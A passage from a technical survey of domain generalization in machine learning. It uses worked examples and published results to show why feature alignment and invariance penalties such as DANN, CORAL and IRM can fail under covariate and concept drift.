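Alignment can bring the source divergence $\epsilon$ in feature space close to zero without determining which features the encoder returns for inputs in regions the sources hardly covered. When the target drifts into such a region, some of its features may fall where the classifier had no training examples, or where the sources had a different class. The error rate can then be high even if the labelling rule never changes.

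### What the penalty leaves open

Two encoders that agree on every input that can occur in a source have the same training loss under DANN, CDANN, CORAL and IRM, even if they differ on all other inputs, because these losses depend only on source examples. The argument also works if those other inputs have a small probability under the sources instead of zero. For example, suppose an encoder aligns the earlier sources $N(0,1)$, $N(1,1)$ and $N(2,1)$, and we change its output arbitrarily for inputs above 5. Even the newest source has only 0.14% of its mass there, so the $\mathcal H$-divergence between the features of any two sources changes by less than 0.003. For the target $N(6,1)$, the same edit can change the features of 84% of the inputs.

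Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a result of this kind for IRM. In their model, an input combines invariant features, which relate to the label in the same way everywhere, with environmental features, whose means differ between domains. If the encoder can be nonlinear, there is a predictor that is nearly optimal for IRM's penalised objective and nearly identical to the ideal invariant predictor on the source data. But on a target whose environmental mean is far enough from the source means, this predictor behaves like ERM on almost every input. The theorem doesn't show that training finds this predictor. The architecture and optimiser also affect how a network behaves away from its training data, and they may lead to a better solution.

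### Two offsets in training, a third in the target

Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, give an example small enough to work out by hand. The label is 1 when a hidden quantity $x_c$ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The developer sees two inputs, $x_1=x_c+\alpha$ and $x_2=\alpha$, where the offset $\alpha$ depends on the domain. Within each class, $x_c$ is uniform on an interval, and so is $x_1$:

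| Domain | Offset $\alpha$ | $x_c$ in class 1 | $x_c$ in class 0 | $x_1$ in class 1 | $x_1$ in class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Source 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Target | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

An encoder that returns $x_1$ is perfectly aligned within each class on the sources. A threshold at 1.5, halfway between the classes, gives 100% accuracy on both. In the target, $x_1$ in class 1 is uniform between 0 and 2, so only a quarter of that class exceeds the threshold. All of class 0 falls below it. With equally common classes, the target accuracy is

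$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{2-1.5}{2}+\tfrac12\cdot 1=62.5\%.$$

Any threshold between 1 and 2 fits the sources perfectly, but target accuracy ranges from 75% to 50% depending on which threshold is learned. The difference $x_1-x_2$ equals $x_c$, so a threshold at 0 on that difference classifies all three domains correctly.

The target's offset lies outside the source range of 1 to 2. To see how much this matters, keep the target's distributions of $x_c$ and change only $\alpha$. The accuracy of the threshold at 1.5 is then

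$$1-\frac{|\alpha-1.5|}{4},$$

until it reaches 50%. It is 100% at an offset of 1.5, 87.5% at either source offset, 62.5% at 0, and no better than chance from $-0.5$ downwards. The loss at the source offsets arises because $x_c$ is distributed differently in the target. The rest comes from drift beyond the range, at 25 percentage points per unit.

Class alignment rules out the difference $x_1-x_2$ because $x_c$ covers different intervals in the two sources, much as feature alignment rules out $X_1$ in the three-variable example from Arjovsky and colleagues. But an encoder could return only whether $x_1-x_2$ is at least 0. This feature has a single value in each class, so it is perfectly aligned too, and it works everywhere. The training objective therefore gives this representation the same perfect score as one that fails on the target.

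Dropping the penalty would not solve the problem. The correct rule leaves no margin on the sources, because class 0 extends up to $x_c=0$ in one source and class 1 starts at $x_c=0$ in the other. A threshold on $x_1$ separates the classes with a gap of width 1, so ordinary training that prefers wide margins would also learn that threshold. The example proves that alignment is insufficient, but it is not evidence that ERM would do better.

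Mahajan and colleagues argue that class alignment is safe if the stable feature has the same distribution within each class in every domain. Their experiment suggests that this condition is not enough in practice. Their data had a complicated stable feature with the same distribution in every source, and a simple linear feature that predicted the label almost perfectly in the sources but was pure noise in the target. Six alignment methods scored between 53% and 65% on the target, and ERM scored 58%. Matching examples that shared a value of the stable feature scored 78%, but this method requires knowing what the stable feature is.

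### When source invariance carries over

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, state the missing assumption in terms of features rather than source mixtures. The variation $V$ of a feature is the largest distance between its distributions in any two domains, within the same class. Its informativeness is how well it separates the classes, measured for each pair of classes in the domain where it separates them least. Invariance carries over if some increasing function $s$, with $s(0)=0$ and no jump at zero, satisfies

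$$V(\phi,\text{all domains})\le s\big(V(\phi,\text{sources})\big)$$

for every sufficiently informative feature $\phi$. They call $s$ an expansion function. The offset problem has none. With total variation as the distance, $x_1$ has variation 0 on the sources and the highest possible informativeness, 1, but its variation rises to 1 once the target is included.

To see whether real data behave better, Ye and colleagues trained thousands of networks on Office-Home, an image benchmark with four styles, and measured about 2 million features. Some features that barely varied across the sources varied widely elsewhere, so no expansion function fitted them all. But one did fit all the features with informativeness of at least 0.15. This is encouraging for alignment because a classifier relies mainly on informative features. However, finding that function required data from the held-out domain,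 which a developer does not have. The four styles, like those of PACS, also have no order.

Source variation can still help choose between models. Ye and colleagues subtracted a multiple of it from validation accuracy and picked the model with the highest result. This raised average accuracy on held-out domains by 1.7 percentage points on PACS, 1.0 on Office-Home and 0.6 on VLCS, compared with selection by validation accuracy alone.

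### Four sources of error

A high target error does not reveal whether the encoder has displaced the features or destroyed them. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, separate these cases by keeping the encoder fixed and refitting the classifier. They compare four error rates:

- $e'_0$: the trained model's error on the sources
- $e'_1$: the lowest error that any classifier of the chosen type can reach on the target's features
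- $e'_2$: the target error of the classifier that is best for sources and targets together
- $e'_3$: the trained model's error on the target

The target error is then a sum of four parts,

$$e'_3=e'_0+(e'_1-e'_0)+(e'_2-e'_1)+(e'_3-e'_2).$$

The table applies this to the offset example, with $x_1$ as the feature.

| Part | Name | What has gone wrong | Offset example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e'_0$ | Training set underfitting | The model fails on the sources themselves | 0 |
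| $e'_1-e'_0$ | Test set inseparability | The target's features no longer separate the classes | 0 |
| $e'_2-e'_1$ | Training-test misalignment | The features separate the classes, but no single classifier suits all domains | 25 points |
| $e'_3-e'_2$ | Classifier non-invariance | A better shared classifier exists, but training did not find it | 12.5 points |

A threshold at 0 would classify the target perfectly, so its features are separable. But half of the target's class 1 lands between 0 and 1, where the sources have class 0. The best shared threshold is 1, which misclassifies that half. Training produced a threshold of 1.5, which also misclassifies the quarter of the target's class 1 that lands between 1 and 1.5, where the sources have no data.

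Galstyan and colleagues also tested invariance directly by training a linear classifier to predict the domain from the features, first on the training domains alone and then with an unseen domain included. Their version of Colored MNIST has five domains, each with its own random "colours" for the digits (vectors of 50 numbers). An unseen domain therefore has new colours, but a digit's shape still determines its label.

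All the algorithms, including ERM, made the training domains hard to tell apart, but the unseen domain usually remained easy to recognise. The unseen domain's features separated the digits well, so almost all of the error came from misalignment or classifier non-invariance, as in the offset example. The error usually exceeded 80% and tended to be higher when the domains were easier to tell apart (correlation 0.4 to 0.5).

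One method that escaped this pattern adds to ERM a penalty (HSIC) on the statistical dependence between features and domain. With a penalty weight near 1, the invariance extended to the unseen domain, and the error there fell to 9%, the same as on the training domains. With a weight of 0.1, the error on the unseen domain stayed above 70% throughout training. So three training domains can be enough to learn an invariance that carries over, but this may depend on a penalty weight that looks unimportant on the sources.

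On the second dataset, Camelyon17, the invariance did carry over to unseen domains. The dataset consists of small images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, three of which were used for training, and the task is to detect tumours. Adding an unseen hospital hardly changed how distinguishable the domains were. But the features of the unseen hospital separated tumour from healthy tissue less well, and this accounted for the largest part of the error in the models that performed well. Invariance and error were uncorrelated. Target features can therefore align with the source features and still lack the information that the classifier needs.

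Galstyan and colleagues then replaced the encoder with a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. The hospitals were easy to tell apart from its features, yet ERM's error on the test hospital fell from 28.7% to 7.7%. They conclude that invariant features are neither necessary nor sufficient. However, the comparison changed the architecture and pretraining as well as the degree of invariance, and they acknowledge that the causal link between invariance and poor features is unclear.

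### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer results are also mixed. *CFL* (2025) trained a network to align the cartoons and sketches in PACS, and this also moved photographs and art paintings closer to them, although the network had seen neither during that training. This agrees with Albuquerque and colleagues' findings on the same dataset. However, the network was pretrained, and whole domains can be close without their classes lining up.

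In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) raised the weight of the CORAL penalty from 1 to 500 on digits that vary in rotation and colour. With the largest number of sources, accuracy on the target fell from 69.4% to 59.8%. On PACS, they added class alignment across all sources to a network that combines several specialised subnetworks, and accuracy fell from 89.1% to 87.1%.

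Their explanation is lost information rather than displaced features. Each additional source adds a constraint, and they prove that, under exact class alignment, adding a source never increases the information that the best features carry about the label. The accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations, but the decomposition by Galstyan and colleagues could distinguish them, because lost information would appear as inseparability and displaced features as misalignment.

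### When the encoder can learn the drifting factor

Defenders of alignment can reply that the sources in these examples are too few or too similar, and that more diverse sources, augmentation or pretraining can supply what is missing. In the offset example, adding a labelled source with the target's distribution would solve the problem. The two classes would overlap in $x_1$, so the classification loss alone would force the network to use $x_2$. But adding a source with an offset of 3 would leave the faulty rule intact unless that source contained class-0 examples with $x_c$ between $-1$ and 0, which fall among the class-1 examples of the other sources.

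Alignment can also hurt accuracy more as the number of sources grows. Nguyen and colleagues divided a fixed amount of training data among more and more sources while keeping the target the same. Accuracy rose at first, then fell from its peak by 2.6 percentage points with the weakest CORAL penalty and by 7.9 with the strongest.

Augmentation works well when the developer knows how the drifting factor acts on the inputs. Adding the same number $c$ to $x_1$ and $x_2$ simulates a different offset and leaves the label unchanged, so the encoder should return the same feature for the original and shifted inputs. For a linear encoder $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, this requires $(w_1+w_2)c=0$. A single nonzero $c$ therefore forces $w_2=-w_1$, which makes the encoder invariant to every offset. A flexible neural network is not guaranteed to be invariant to offsets that the augmented data don't cover. Mahajan and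 colleagues recommend this kind of matching in general, so that different versions of the same object have the same representation.

Blending source inputs is less useful against drift. Shui and colleagues prove a bound in which a smoother encoder limits the damage from an unfamiliar target:

$$\text{target error}\le\text{average source error}+\kappa+a(\phi)\,\tau.$$

All errors here weight the classes equally. $\kappa$ is the largest remaining difference between the sources' features within a class, and $\tau$ bounds the distance from the target's inputs to the nearest source within each class. $a(\phi)$ is the largest total variation between the encoder's outputs for any two inputs. For a deterministic encoder, $a(\phi)$ is 1 unless the output is constant, so smoothness improves the bound only for noisy encoders.

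In practice, they penalise rapid changes in the features at random blends of source inputs, and they show that augmentation by interpolation has a similar smoothing effect. But blends lie between the sources, so in the offset example any blend of class-1 inputs still has $x_1$ between 2 and 4, and any blend of class-0 inputs has it between $-1$ and 1. The threshold at 1.5 still classifies the blended data perfectly, and the target's offset of 0 never appears.

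The encoder may already have learned about the drifting factor during pretraining. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tested how much this helps, using a model pretrained on 400 million captioned images. They split five benchmarks by how closely the model matched each image to the name of its class before any further training. The best single method, CLIPood, reached 84.7% accuracy on well-matched images and 57.1% on the others.

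Some of the poorly matched images are harder, but that does not explain the whole difference. A model that also trained on target data reached 91.0% on the better-matched images and 75.8% on the poorly matched ones, and CLIPood fell short of it by 6 and 19 points, respectively. CORAL did not close the gap, scoring 45.8% on the poorly matched images against 47.0% for ERM.

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, warn that web-scale pretraining may already cover many benchmarks, so good results on them may not reflect performance on unseen domains. They also argue that standard invariance losses can harm models pretrained this way by making them discard useful information about the domain. Their method strengthens the domain information in the encoder and separates it from the features used for classification.

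For drift over time, the usefulness of pretraining depends on when its data were collected. Recent web photographs probably include the hairstyles of the 2000s, so a network pretrained on them could help a developer whose labelled portraits end in 1990. But they cannot include fashions that arose after they were collected. Some regularities do persist beyond the period covered by the training data. *TIF* (2025) reports that training for invariance across time periods slowed the decay of Android malware detectors on a ten-year dataset. However, new malware families can still appear after deployment, with patterns not found in any earlier period.

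## When the relation between inputs and labels drifts

Even if an encoder avoids all of these problems and its features have the same distribution in every source and target domain, the model can still fail if the relation between features and labels changes, as it does for long hair in the school portraits. Under such concept drift, no single predictor is right in every domain, however well the features are aligned.

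### A slope that changes in every domain

In domain $t$, let

$$y=t\,z+\text{noise}.$$

The input $z$ has mean 0, variance 1 and the same distribution in every domain. The source domains are $t=1$ to $4$, with equally many examples each, and the target domains come later. In domain $t$, a predictor $bz$ has an expected squared error of $(t-b)^2$ plus the noise variance. No predictor can avoid the noise, so $(t-b)^2$ is the excess error.

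| Predictor | Slope $b$ | Average excess on the sources | Excess at $t=5$ | Excess at $t=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training (ERM) | 2.5 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 30.25 |
| Strict invariant predictor | 0 | 7.5 | 25 | 64 |
| Newest source only | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 16 |

Pooled training averages the four slopes. A developer comparing the three predictors on held-out source data would choose the pooled one, although the newest source's slope is better on both targets. If the drift continues as before, a straight line through the four source slopes would predict the target slopes, 5 and 8, exactly.

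Feature alignment has no effect here because $z$ already has the same distribution in every domain. The DANN and CORAL penalties have nothing to correct, so training reduces to ERM. In the bound by Albuquerque and colleagues, the source divergence $\epsilon$ and the distance to the source mixture $\gamma$ are both zero, so the difficulty comes entirely from the labelling mismatch.

IRM does respond to the drift, by discarding $z$. For any encoder $\phi$, the average label in domain $t$ given the feature value $h$ is

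$$\mathbb E_t[Y\mid\phi(z)=h]=t\;\mathbb E[z\mid\phi(z)=h].$$

The expectation on the right is the same in all domains, so the left side must have the same value at $t=1$ and $t=2$, which is possible only if it is zero. The best prediction from invariant features is therefore 0 for every input, whether or not the encoder is linear.

The practical version of IRM replaces the constraint with a penalty of weight $\lambda$, and its solution lies between ERM and the strict solution. In this example, minimising its objective gives a slope of 2.40 for $\lambda=0.01$, 2.06 for $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.09 for $\lambda=1$. Every positive $\lambda$ moves the slope from 2.5 towards 0, and so away from 5.

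### How far a fixed rule falls behind

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, analyse a more general version of this problem for classification. A single number $c$ gives each domain's position, and the correct class scores are

$$f^*(Z,c)=(\beta_{\text{base}}+c\,\beta_{\text{shift}})\,Z.$$

The features $Z$ have the same distribution in every domain, but the matrix that turns them into scores changes with $c$. The slope example is the case $\beta_{\text{base}}=0$, $\beta_{\text{shift}}=1$ and $c=t$, with squared error instead of cross-entropy.

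A fixed rule uses one coordinate $c_{\text{inv}}$ for all targets. If $\beta_{\text{shift}}$ affects the class probabilities at all, the fixed rule has positive excess risk on every target whose coordinate $c_0$ differs from $c_{\text{inv}}$. Now take a competitor that uses an estimate $\hat c$ of the target's coordinate. The two excess risks satisfy

$$\frac{\text{excess risk with }\hat c}{\text{excess risk with }c_{\text{inv}}}\le\frac{L}{\mu}\cdot\frac{(c_0-\hat c)^2}{(c_0-c_{\text{inv}})^2},$$

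where $L$ and $\mu$ are upper and lower limits on the curvature of the loss. For squared error the two limits coincide and the inequality becomes an equality. At $t=5$, for example, the newest source's slope has $1/6.25=0.16$ times the excess error of the pooled slope.

For cross-entropy, the constant depends on how confident the predictions become. With two classes and all probabilities between 10% and 90%, $\mu/L$ is 0.36, and the bound guarantees an improvement only if $\hat c$ is less than 0.6 times as far from the target as $c_{\text{inv}}$. With probabilities between 1% and 99%, the 0.6 falls to 0.2. An estimate that does not meet this condition may still beat the fixed rule.

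Jiang and colleagues present the fixed rule as a stand-in for invariant prediction, but the inequality holds for any coordinate that does not depend on the target. All three predictors in the table above are fixed in this sense, including the one that uses only the newest source. The result therefore counts against every fixed predictor, with or without an invariance penalty.

If the score in a two-class problem is $tz$, with $t > 0$, the best guess depends only on the sign of $z$. Increasing the slope $t$ from 1 to 8 makes the labels more certain but leaves every best guess unchanged, so this drift affects predicted probabilities rather than accuracy. Accuracy falls when drift changes the relative weights of several inputs, because that moves the boundary between the classes.

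### Telling the model which domain it is in

Jiang and colleagues prove that giving the model the domain's style as an extra input does not repair pooled training if the model is additive, meaning that it only adds up its inputs. Every such predictor has an average excess risk of at least a constant times the variance of $c$. In the slope example, the minimum is exactly the variance of the numbers 1 to 4, the 1.25 in the table. An additive model can use the date to raise or lower all its predictions together, but the drift changes the slope. The bound does not apply to a model that can multiply $z$ by $t$, which fits all four sources perfectly even with pooled training.

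*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) develops this option. The paper identifies posterior drift, another name for concept drift, as the key case in which knowing the domain at test time can strictly help. Its domain-informed ERM needs a description of each domain, or unlabelled target data as a substitute. On PACS, with linear classifiers on pretrained image models, the extra information raised accuracy from 91.7% to 93.3% for one small model but made no difference for a large model that already scored 98.6%.

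Jiang and colleagues' method, LADDER, uses unlabelled target data to choose which source classifiers to use. One encoder extracts content for prediction, and a gradient reversal layer helps remove domain information from it. Another encoder extracts style, such as background or lighting. LADDER then freezes both encoders and fits one classifier per source. For a new domain, it measures the distance $d$ between the styles of the target's inputs and those of each source's inputs. It selects the $K$ closest sources and averages their classifiers' scores, with weights proportional to $e^{-d/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a constant.

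This assumes that domains with similar styles have similar labelling rules. In the slope example, $z$ looks the same in every domain, so it can't be used to tell which domains are similar. Suppose, then, that each input also has a style value whose distribution moves by one unit per domain, and that $K=2$ and $\tau=1$. For the target at 5, the sources at 4 and 3 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, which gives a slope of 3.73 and an excess error of 1.6. For the target at 8, both distances are three units larger, so the weights don't change. LADDER therefore acts as another fixed rule beyond the newest source, and with the slope still at 3.73, the excess error rises to 18.2.

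No choice of $K$ and $\tau$ can raise the slope above 4, since an average with positive weights never exceeds its largest member. The restriction to source mixtures therefore applies to labelling rules as well as input distributions. Jiang and colleagues leave extrapolation beyond such convex combinations to future work.

LADDER's excess risk provably goes to zero as the number of samples and the number of sources $E$ grow, if $K/E$ also shrinks. One term of the bound is proportional to $(K/E)^{1/d_{\mathcal M}}$, where $d_{\mathcal M}$ is the number of dimensions in which styles vary. With three dimensions, halving this term takes eight times as many sources. More importantly, the proof assumes that the sources eventually fill the neighbourhood of the target. Adding domains between 1 and 4 doesn't satisfy this assumption for a target at 8, because none of them is closer to 8 than the source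 at 4.

Where targets do resemble some of the sources, the weights can matter a great deal. On iWildCam, a set of photographs from wildlife cameras at many locations, LADDER classified 61.7% of the test images correctly. Weighting the same source classifiers equally gave 44.4%, while ERM reached 42.3% and IRM 34.6%. But LADDER's macro F1, a score that counts rare species as much as common ones, was 11.6%, compared with 14.7% for another method that adapts to unlabelled target data. Different species live at different locations, so part of the gain in accuracy may come from favouring the species common at each location. The weights added far less on satellite images grouped by year.

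### Every added source is another constraint

Requiring invariance across more sources can only narrow the choice of features. In the slope example this happens in one step: a single source permits $z$, and a second source with a different slope rules it out. Nguyen and colleagues describe the general case as a shrinking invariant subspace. They score an encoder with features $Z$ by

$$J(\phi)=I(Z;Y)-\lambda\sum_{i<j}I(Z;D\mid Y,\,D\in\{i,j\}).$$

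Here $I(Z;Y)$ is the information the features carry about the label. Each term in the sum is the information the features carry about which of two sources an example came from, once the class is known. A term is zero exactly when the two sources have the same feature distribution within each class. Going from 3 sources to 17 raises the number of pairs from 3 to 136.

None of these terms can be negative, so adding a source never raises an encoder's score. When the best encoder aligns the sources exactly, its score is $I(Z;Y)$, so adding a source cannot increase the label information either.

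The inequality is not strict, and adding a source that agrees with the old ones removes no label information. The argument also uses a fixed population to measure label information, and it does not show whether the lost information would have been useful in the target. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with rotated, coloured digits shows that losing information can help. In the target, colour was unrelated to the label. With three or five sources, CORAL scored about 51% on this two-class task, hardly better than guessing. With nine sources and the lowest penalty weight, it reached 72.0%, close to the 75% ceiling set by label noise. Accuracy declined only beyond nine sources. The first additional sources apparently helped by showing that colour was unreliable.

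Nguyen and colleagues construct four domains with two features to show that invariance across all sources can also discard useful information. In domains 1 and 2, $X_1$ equals the label and $X_2$ is noise. In domains 3 and 4, the roles are reversed. They argue that a single representation invariant across all four domains must suppress at least one of the features, whereas a separate representation for each pair of domains can preserve both.

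The accuracy lost by requiring invariance depends on the noise. Suppose the noise is a fair coin flip between $-1$ and $+1$, like the label. Then the sum $X_1+X_2$ has the same distribution within each class in all four domains, so it is a permissible invariant feature. Half the time the sum is $2$ or $-2$, which determines the label. Otherwise it is $0$, and a classifier on the sum has to guess, so it is right 75% of the time. Using $X_1$ in the first pair and $X_2$ in the second gives 100%, but this requires knowing which pair a domain belongs to, which the input does not always reveal. When $X_1=1$ and $X_2=-1$, both pairs are equally likely, and they imply opposite labels. Without further information about the pair, no predictor averages more than 75% over the four domains, so using only the invariant feature loses no accuracy in that case.

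MESSI, a method from Nguyen and colleagues, is designed to find such groups automatically. A router distributes the inputs among several subnetworks, and the alignment penalty applies mainly between domains that use the same subnetwork for the same class. On the digits, MESSI scored 75.3% with nine sources and still scored 73.5% with 17. On PACS it scored 90.9%, compared with 89.1% for the same architecture without alignment. These results support aligning fewer domains together if the groups look different enough for a router to separate them. They are less encouraging for steady drift, where a target with slope 5 belongs to no group in the training data.

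### Keeping features whose meaning changes

A stronger departure from fixed invariance is to keep features whose relation to the label changes in every domain, as long as the change follows a pattern. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Evolving Domain Generalization through Dynamic Latent Representations*, make the case for this with a model in which the label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The features consist of an invariant part $z_c$ and an evolving part $z_t$:

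$$z_c\sim N(y\mu_c,\sigma_c^2I),\qquad z_t\sim N(y\mu_t,\sigma_t^2I).$$

The mean $\mu_c$ is the same in all domains, while $\mu_t$ depends on its own earlier values. The theorem states that in every domain $t$, some classifier that uses both parts has a lower risk than the best classifier that uses only $z_c$. For example, with one feature of each kind, variances of 1 and $\mu_c=\mu_t=1$, the best classifier on $z_c$ is right 84% of the time, and the best classifier on both features is right 92% of the time. The formal version of the theorem applies to logistic loss. For the error rate, it also requires that the omitted features sometimes outweigh the others and reverse the decision.

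This is hard to dispute as a statement about the value of information, because anyone who knows how a feature relates to the label does at least as well with it as without it. But the better classifier depends on $\mu_t$, and the theorem does not show that $\mu_t$ for a future domain can be learned from the sources. In the numerical example, a classifier that keeps weighting both features equally beats one that uses $z_c$ alone only while $\mu_t$ stays above 0.41. If $\mu_t$ falls to 0, the equal-weight classifier's accuracy drops to 76%.

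The argument for using evolving features therefore depends on how accurate the forecast is. MISTS, the method of Xie and colleagues, forecasts with recurrent networks that model both the evolving features and the classifier's weights as sequences. It also penalizes overlap between the information in the invariant features and the information in the evolving ones. Across seven datasets, MISTS averaged 69.9% accuracy on future domains, compared with 62.3% for ERM and 62.4% for IRM.

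Their ablation on rotated digits shows where the gain came from:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 47.5% |
| Without evolving features | 45.7% |
| Without invariant features | 10.2% |
| Both kinds of feature, but a fixed classifier | 42.1% |
| ERM | 41.6% |

Without invariant features, the method did no better than guessing among ten digits. The evolving features added less than two points, and the changing classifier added more than five. On this dataset, changing how the model used its features over time therefore helped more than changing the features themselves. Rotation is a smooth, regular form of drift, which should suit a forecasting method.

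### What invariance protects against

The slope example is unfair to invariance in one respect, because nothing in it is stable. Add an input $a$, independent of $z$ and also with mean 0 and variance 1, whose effect never changes:

$$y=3a+t\,z+\text{noise}.$$

An invariant predictor can now keep $a$ and predict $3a$. This explains 9 units of the variance of $y$ in every domain, whatever the value of $t$. The predictor still ignores $z$, which adds $t^2$ to its error, as before.

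Whether to use $z$ as well depends on what the developer expects of the drift. Suppose the future slope has mean $m$ and variance $v$, given everything known from the sources. Using a slope $b$ then has an expected excess error of

$$\mathbb E\,(t-b)^2=(m-b)^2+v.$$

Unpredictable change does not by itself justify discarding $z$. Ignoring $z$ adds $m^2+v$ to the error, so it is the best choice only if $m=0$, when the past gives no reason to expect a positive effect rather than a negative one. If the slopes vary independently around a common mean, the average of the source slopes is a sensible estimate of $m$, which favours pooled training. If each slope equals the previous one plus an unpredictable step with mean zero, $m$ is the newest slope.

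The case for invariance is stronger when a developer cares about the worst outcome. If the slope may lie anywhere between $-r$ and $r$, the largest possible error with slope $b$ is $(r+|b|)^2$, which is smallest at $b=0$. The same trade-off appears in classification. Let the label be the sign of $3a+tz$, without noise and with Gaussian inputs:

| Rule | Error at $t=5$ | Error at $t=0$ |
|---|---|---|
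| Invariant: sign of $3a$ | 33% | 0% |
| Pooled slope: sign of $3a+2.5z$ | 11% | 22% |
| Newest slope: sign of $3a+4z$ | 3% | 30% |

The invariant rule is by far the worst of the three if the drift continues, but it is the only one that makes no mistakes if $z$ loses its effect on the label.

A developer who can obtain a few labels from the target can combine invariance with adaptation. *Invariant Subspace Decomposition* (2024) splits a linear relation that changes over time into a time-invariant part and a time-dependent part. The method can estimate the invariant part from the whole history and use it to predict in periods without labelled data. When a small labelled sample from the new period is available, the method uses it to adapt to the time-dependent part.

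Reusing the stable coefficients can greatly reduce error on the target. Suppose there are 50 stable inputs and one drifting input, all independent and Gaussian, with a noise variance of 1 and 60 labelled examples from the target. Refitting all 51 coefficients by least squares gives an expected excess error of 6.4. If the stable coefficients are already known, fitting only the remaining one lowers this to 0.02. Even when the invariant part predicts poorly by itself, it reduces how much the model has to relearn.

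Both the worst-case argument and the decomposition depend on the effect of $a$ staying at 3 after the last source. The effect was 3 in four sources, which is evidence that it will stay at 3 but not a guarantee.

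## Regularities that hold in every source and then break

In the slope example, the developer could see from the sources that the relation between input and label was changing. A relation can also stay the same in every source and change only afterwards. Some feature of the inputs may still predict the label after the change, but the developer cannot tell from the sources which one.

### Two features with equally steady records

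Suppose a classifier can use two yes-or-no features of a school portrait, $A$ and $B$, to tell boys from girls. Boys and girls are equally common, and the two features are independent given the sitter's sex. $A$ indicates the right sex 75% of the time in every source and target period. $B$, which is whether the sitter wears a tie, indicates the right sex 90% of the time under the dress code of the source periods. The school then relaxes the code, and $B$'s accuracy falls to 60% in the first target period and 30% in the second.

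$B$ passes a source-based test of invariance because $P(Y\mid B)$ is the same in every source. $A$ also passes, as do the two features together. IRM picks the invariant predictor with the lowest source loss, but its constraint rules nothing out here, so it reduces to ERM. When the features disagree, $B$ is right three times out of four, so the best classifier always follows $B$. Its accuracy is 90% on the sources and falls to 60% and then 30% as the target domains drift. Feature alignment doesn't change this, because the distribution of $B$ within each class is also the same in every source.

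More source data of the same kind would not help. In another possible future, $B$ stays at 90% and $A$ deteriorates. The training data are identical in both cases, so any method returns the same classifier. Unlabelled target portraits would reveal a change, because the share on which the two features agree falls from 70% to 55% and then to 40%. But these figures would be the same whether the tie became unreliable or it stayed reliable and $A$ dropped to 56% and then 38%.

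Now suppose the school enforced the dress code unevenly, so that $B$ predicts $Y$ correctly 80%, 90% and 95% of the time in three source periods. $P(Y\mid B)$ then differs between sources, so the invariance constraint rules out $B$.

| Source record of $B$ | Method | Sources (average) | First target | Second target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90% | ERM or IRM | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| 80%, 90%, 95% | ERM | 88% | 60% | 30% |
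| 80%, 90%, 95% | IRM | 75% | 75% | 75% |

This is the best case for IRM, which loses 13 points on the sources and gains 15 and then 45 on the targets. It also does better than extrapolation would, because extrapolating the rising trend in the sources would mean relying on the tie even more. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in this setting, any two sources with different values for $B$ are enough to rule out every invariant predictor except the one that uses $A$ and one that ignores both features.

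### What a test of invariance can identify

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, works out which sets of inputs pass such a test. If the label arises from its direct causes by the same mechanism in every source, any set that contains all the direct causes and none of the label's effects is invariant, and it remains invariant if a harmless extra input is added. For these to be the only invariant sets, the sources must vary in two ways. The relation between the label and its effects must change, which excludes sets containing an effect. The causes must also change in a way that alters the label's distribution when one of them is left out, which excludes sets with a missing cause. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives similar conditions and adds that spurious predictors must not exactly compensate for an omitted invariant one.

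In an abstract version of the example, let $A$ be a cause of the label and $B$ an effect. If $B$ agrees with the label 90% of the time in every source, nothing relevant varies between sources, so all four sets of inputs pass the invariance test: $A$, $B$, both, and the empty set. If the agreement is 80%, 90% and 95% in three sources, the sets containing $B$ fail. $A$ alone still passes, and so does the empty set, because neither $A$ nor the label changes in frequency. Invariant causal prediction, the older method on which IRM builds, reports only the inputs common to all accepted sets, so here it would report none. IRM uses $A$ because it lowers the source loss, which is also why it used $B$ in the first case.

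The test is unreliable on finite samples. In Patel's calibration experiments, two natural designs rejected truly invariant sets 49% and 100% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Patel's final design still rejected them somewhat too often. The test also can compare sources only where their inputs overlap, and steady drift shrinks that overlap.

How much data the task takes depends on how strongly the unstable relation varies. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study linear Gaussian data with $d$ dimensions, of which $k$ are invariant. If the remaining dimensions relate to the label identically in every source, no amount of data identifies the invariant part. If they differ by a separation $s$, and the differences cover all the spurious directions, the critical sample size per source is proportional to

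$$\frac{k(d-k)}{E\,s^2},$$

where $E$ is the number of sources. Halving the separation quadruples the data required. In one of their synthetic experiments, raising the separation from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features that the method found from 20% to 100%.

A simple diagnostic is to measure how much each feature's correlation with the label varies across sources. In the uneven version, the correlation for $B$ is 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, a range of 0.3, while the range for $A$ is zero. In the first version both ranges are zero, so the developer would learn that these sources cannot separate the two features, but not which one to drop.

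### How many sources rule out the wrong features

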